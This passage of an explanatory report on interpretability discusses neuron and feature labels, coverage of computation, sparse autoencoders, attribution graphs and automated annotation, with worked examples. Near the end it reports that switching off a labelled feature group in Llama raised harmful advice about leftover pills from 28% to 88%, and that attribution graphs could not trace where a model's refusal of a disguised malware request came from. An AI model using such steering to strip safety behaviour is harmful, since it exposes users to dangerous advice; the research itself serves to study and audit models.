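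Each position makes sense for a different decision. Yan and colleagues give the example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its neurons supposedly represents cloudy areas of the lung, but responds to markings added by a particular hospital. Finding such a neuron is a good reason to distrust the network, even if nobody has examined the other neurons, but failing to find one is a much weaker reason to trust it.

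Label spreading is especially limited in showing that nothing is missing, because it looks for units that resemble a seed. It can miss a melanoma unit unlike every seed, as well as information about melanoma that the network spreads across many units.

A team can reduce the effect of repeated attempts by reserving a second check for the final design. If this check also detects 90% of flawed networks, the chance that a flawed network is accepted falls from 88% to about 9%. This assumes that the two checks miss flaws independently, which is unlikely if both rely on labels from the same seeds.

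## How much of a network the labels make readable

Suppose 40% of a network's units carry a label and 95% of these labels are right. Then 38% of the units have a correct label, 2% have a wrong one and 60% have none. These percentages don't measure how much of the network's work people can follow, because some units affect the output far more than others.

Coverage of computation is the share of the influence on an output that passes through labelled units. It can be much higher or lower than the share of units that are labelled. For example, one-to-one matching reaches a smaller share of neurons in larger networks, but coverage of computation could still be high if the matched neurons have most of the influence.

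Even if every unit had a correct label, people would not know how the units work together.

Example:

Two hypothetical networks both answer "Austin" when a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Both have active units correctly labelled "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". In the first network, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which activates "say Austin". In the second, "Dallas" activates both of the other units directly, and "Texas" has no further effect. Switching off "Texas" therefore changes the answer only in the first network.

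### Explanations that combine many labels

An explanation of an output usually relies on several units, so even a low label error rate matters. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 labels in a 20-unit explanation are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The table shows this probability for other cases.

| Label error rate | 5 units | 20 units | 50 units |
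|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.5% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Errors in spread labels are rarely independent, because one wrong seed can mislabel a whole group.

Example:

The labels in a 20-unit explanation might come from four seeds, five from each. If each seed has a 5% chance of being wrong and all its copies are wrong with it, the probability that all 20 labels are right is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The average number of wrong labels is still one, but an explanation with any wrong labels has at least five. Wrong labels from the same seed agree with one another, so a reader has less reason to suspect them than a single label that looks out of place.

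Clustered errors also affect some topics much more than others. A wrong "dog heads" seed could spoil most explanations of dog photographs without affecting those of street scenes. The average of 0.81 would then be inaccurate for both topics, so an explanation's error rate should come from spot-checking the kind of unit it uses.

### What no label reaches

Labels on SAE features can describe only what the SAE reconstructs, and the usual measure of this, the share of total variation explained, can be very misleading. In Qwen-2.5-7B, nearly all the variation in the activations lies along a single direction, which SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts only the remaining variation as content. Its SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33.0% of the content unexplained. Across the models in the study, 12% to 33%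 of the content was unexplained with 64 features active at a time.

Example:

Suppose the total variation in a layer is 1,000, of which 999 lies along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs all the variation along this direction and two thirds of the rest explains 99.97% of the total, although it misses a third of the content in the other directions.

An SAE can also rebuild activations well with the wrong features. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variation but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features, even when all of them were equally common. Correct labels for that SAE's features would reveal little about what produced the data.

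Units that the software leaves unlabelled are another gap, because they still affect the network's output. A team can bring its label error rate close to zero by leaving nearly every unit unlabelled, so the error rate means little without the share of units that were labelled.

### Tracing one output

An attribution graph shows which units influenced an output on one prompt, and through which other units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built such graphs for an 18-layer language model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku:

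1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. Instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, it predicts the outputs of the network's MLPs, and each feature can contribute to its own layer and all later ones.
2. They run the network on a prompt and substitute the features for the MLPs. Error nodes supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and attention stays as it was in the original run.
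3. They calculate the influence of each active feature on later ones. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight that connects them on this prompt.
4. They remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. People group features that play similar roles into supernodes and label each group.

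The graph reproduces the output exactly, but only because it includes error nodes, which nobody can read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these nodes are specific to one input, so the match holds for that input alone. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same most likely next token as the original network on 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original network completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that removing the error nodes from similar graphs of SAE features severely disrupts the network.

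Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for the influential ones. It defines replacement as the share of the influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error node.

Example:

In an invented graph, a "Texas" feature gets 3 of its 4 units of activation from the word "Dallas" and 1 from an error node. The score for "Austin" is 5, with 4 from "Texas" and 1 from another error node. The readable shares are 75% for "Texas" and 80% for "Austin", so completeness lies between 0.75 and 0.80. Replacement is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60.

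Replacement is the stricter score because losses multiply along a path. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to produce longer paths, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

A high score can also come from using more features, which gives people more to read. In the *Cross-Layer TopK* comparison, one transcoder had the second-best of four replacement scores despite having the worst reconstruction, because it had 452 features active per token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for testing the whole network with features in place of its MLPs, since the features should be able to explain the network's behaviour on their own.

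To measure labels with these scores, one can count every unlabelled feature as an error node too. The replacement score is then the share of influence that passes only through labelled features.

### Labels for one prompt

A supernode label is a narrower claim than a seed label because it describes only the role that a group of features plays in one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completed the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". They grouped three features that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered here. In another prompt, their "Michael Jordan" supernode even included a feature that was more active on "synergy" than on his name. That grouping is reasonable for explaining one output, but "Michael Jordan" would be a poor seed label for the feature.

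People wrote these labels, sometimes starting from machine-written ones. The researchers generally found the human labels more reliable, and found that even imperfect labels were enough to reveal significant structure in a graph. An explanation with a wrong label can therefore still be useful, as long as people treat it as a hypothesis and test its main steps.

For example, the graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the activations of features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the separate paths would suggest. Tests like this provide evidence about how units work together that labels alone cannot.

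### Probe prompting

Grouping features by hand can take an experienced researcher about two hours per prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replaced most of this work with fixed rules:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them.
2. Software records where each feature of the original graph is most active in these probe prompts.
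3. Rules assign the feature one of four roles. It may detect a particular word, respond to a family of related words, represent a relation, or make a coming word more likely.
4. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Those whose role or name varies too much between probes stay out.

One feature was most active on "is" in the original prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)" instead of treating it as an "is" detector.

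For this prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features (39%) into eight supernodes. When only these features counted as readable, completeness was 0.83 and replacement was 0.53. A subgraph that people annotated had 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement of 0.30. A small, well-chosen set of features can therefore cover a large share of the computation on one prompt.

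To test the names, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma 2 2B give the wrong capital by suppressing features linked to one state and amplifying the corresponding features for another. They tried replacing each of the other 49 states with Texas, which worked in 40 cases. It worked in 38 when the features for Texas came from the human annotation, and in none with random features. This comparison tests only the human labels for Texas, because nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs.

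The success rate varied greatly between topics:

| Topic | Pairs | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures count a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, after a search for the best strength. The random features had the same advantages, so these don't explain the difference, but a person who changed the named features once at a standard strength would succeed less often. For the states, changing all three groups (city, state and capital) was the best combination in only 15% of pairs. The failures may also come from the transcoder or the graph, so they do not prove that the names were wrong.

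### A language model as annotator

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model, GPT-5 mini, group the features, and used no probes. The model described each feature from five texts that activated it and the tokens it promoted. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and reviewed the result. It could leave features out. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 features cost about $0.05.

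The main test used 100 prompts about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The model produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. Manual review of the other three showed that the model had missed suitable features in two and that the graph contained none in the third. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

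The researchers also compared the model's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In a separate call, a model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. When the grouping model had sorted each graph's 100 most influential features, the pick was correct 83.1% of the time for its groups and 66.6% for the human ones. This test is biased towards the model's groups, because the model had formed them from the same kind of description. When the test used texts that activate the features instead, the scores were 82.1% for the model's groups and 81.8% for the human ones.

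Groups can score well without explaining how the network computes its answer, as they did on addition. On about 200 addition prompts, the model produced 1,885 supernodes, but only 12 had names that described a step in the calculation. Most named digits or other tokens, even though earlier work had found separate paths for exact digits and approximate size. On a sample of these graphs, the groups were still coherent enough to score 87% on the test with ten descriptions.

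The choice of units also affected coverage. On the capitals prompts, the model grouped 60.2% of transcoder features but only 21.6% of ordinary neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept.

Their method ignores where features are and how they are connected. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead group neurons by which words contributed to their activation and which output tokens they made more or less likely. A language model then labels the groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups had little effect on the top answers, so a reader could not have told from the labels alone which groups mattered.

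### What each use requires

The requirements below are rough guides based on the calculations above, since no study has established thresholds for these uses.

| Use | Coverage needed | Acceptable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding units for a topic | Low, unless people need every such unit | 10% or more, if a person checks each result |
| Steering the output | Only the units to change | Few, in labels about effects |
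| Choosing what a person inspects | Moderate | Many, if the selection beats a random one |
| Explaining one output | Most of the influence on that output | About 0.5% for 20 unchecked labels |
| Declaring a network free of a process | Everything that could carry out the process, on all relevant inputs | Almost none |

Current methods are good enough for finding some units on a topic, but finding all of them is much harder. If a search for "melanoma" returns 20 units and 10% of the labels are wrong, a person wastes about two checks, or ten minutes.

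Present evidence supports steering with groups of units whose effects someone has tested on the intended kind of prompt, but not steering by label alone. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that led Llama to give harmful advice about leftover pills in 28% of replies. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. Switching off another, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced it to 0%, although the label would suggest an increase.

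Labels can also help people choose which graphs to examine. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, and a language model selected 10 for review, two of which the researchers found interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had planned ahead. The selection is useful if interesting graphs are rare, but the researchers did not report how many a random ten would contain.

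An explanation of one output can reach a low error rate because it uses few enough units for a person to check every label. Checking 20 labels at five minutes each takes under two hours, so spread labels can serve as drafts. Incomplete coverage is a greater obstacle than wrong labels. The replacement score of 0.53 means that almost half of the influence on the Dallas answer still passes through something outside the named groups.

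Attribution graphs can also miss the main step. When Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it had recognised that option. The missing step was in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of these patterns to the graphs. The evidence so far therefore supports partial explanations of simple outputs, with interventions to test the main steps.

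No present method can support a claim that a network is free of some process, because that would require the guarantee Wentworth asked for. Coverage may also be lowest in the cases where such a claim matters most. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malware that was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

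A process can also depend on features that are inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When this happens by mistake, the model may invent an answer. An ordinary attribution graph shows only active features, so it leaves out the suppressed ones.

Even good coverage would not be enough if the labels were too coarse. Someone searching the 1,885 arithmetic supernodes for steps in the calculation would find almost none, even though the network was adding numbers.
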